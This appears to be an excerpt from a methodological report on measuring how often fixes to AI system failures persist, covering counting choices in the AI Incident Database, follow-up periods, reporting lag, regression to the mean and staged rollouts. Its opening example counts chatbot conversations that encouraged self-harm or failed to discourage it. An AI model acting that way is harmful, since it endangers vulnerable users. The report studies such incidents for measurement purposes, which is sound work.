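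Its main example shows how much the result can depend on whether one counts database entries or conversations. It searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. There were 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. But some entries describe thousands of people, so the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. The larger increase mostly reflects a few broad statements added to the database in 2025, including one from OpenAI.

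### Short follow-up

As with the Linux patches, recent fixes can look much better than old ones. Suppose 20% of fixes don't remove the failure mode, and each remaining failure mode causes an event about once a year, at random. The share of fixes that have visibly failed would be 4% after three months, 13% after one year and 17% after two. A company that made most of its fixes last quarter would seem far better at fixing failures than an equally good company that made most of its fixes two years ago.

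The simplest remedy is to watch every fix for the same period and leave out those too recent to have been watched that long. This discards data, so medical researchers often use survival analysis, which calculates each month's risk from only the cases still being observed that month. For AI systems, the amount of use is usually a better measure of follow-up than calendar time. A failure mode in a tax chatbot might not appear from May to December because few people ask about tax in those months.

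Late records also hide recurrences. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date a harm began with the date a database listed for it, in cases where they knew both. The listed date was later by a median of 117 days, and by at least 485 days in a quarter of cases. A researcher who closes a study promptly will therefore miss recurrences that have not yet reached the database.

### Fixes made after a bad month

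Companies tend to fix a system when it is failing unusually often. Suppose a system fails four times a month on average, purely at random, and the company makes a fix whenever it sees eight or more failures in a month. That would happen about once every 20 months. Those months would average 8.7 failures, and the months that follow would average four. A fix that does nothing would therefore seem to cut failures by 54%, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

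The same effect also exaggerates the benefit of fixes that work. If a fix halved the true rate, failures would drop from 8.7 to 2, an apparent reduction of 77%.

A researcher can reduce the problem by leaving out the bad month and using a longer period before it as the baseline. This would be a mistake if the system itself had changed, for example because a new software release introduced the failure. The right baseline is then the time since that release, even if it is short. The company's update records should show whether there was such a change.

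A comparison group is better still. Suppose a company installs a fix on half of its systems, chosen at random, and updates the rest a month later. Both halves will have had the same bad spell and the same publicity, so any difference between them is good evidence about the fix. The delay exposes some people to a known fault, which is hard to defend when the harm is serious, though many companies already roll out updates in stages for practical reasons.

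### What a published persistence rate must state

Suppose a researcher reports that 3% of 200 AI fixes failed. Readers can't interpret this without knowing:

- how she divided failures into failure modes, and whether a later event that she filed as new also joined the 200;
- the rule for linking a later event to an old failure, with its s and f as measured on similar records;
- how many later events she compared with each failure mode, and on what date she copied the database;
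- when each fix reached the systems concerned, and whether the later dates are those of events or of reports;
- how long she watched each fix, and how much people used the system in that time;
- for any claim that a fix reduced failures, the number of events and the exposure on both sides, the confidence interval, and the reason for choosing that baseline;
- how many later events she could not classify.

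Atherton and McGregor warn that counts in the AI Incident Database may change when editors clean up past records, so they tell people who work from a copy to note its date.

If measured error rates aren't available, the researcher can still publish the results under both a strict and a loose rule. If 6 of the 200 fixes failed under the strict rule and 28 under the loose one, the researcher would report 3% and 14%. Readers can then correct both figures using whatever error rates they find plausible. The rates used earlier give about 5% in both cases.

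When some cases are unresolved, the persistence rate is better reported as a range. If the strict rule confirms that 6 of the 200 failure modes recurred and leaves another 14 undecided, the rate under that rule is between 3% and 10%. Kumar and colleagues also calculated a range, for the share of AI agent failures that caused real harm. Their figure was 33%, but the label for the agent's role was disputed in 113 records, and settling all of those one way or the other gave a range of 27% to 42%. Collecting more cases of the same quality would not narrow such a range, because about the same share of them would be unclear.
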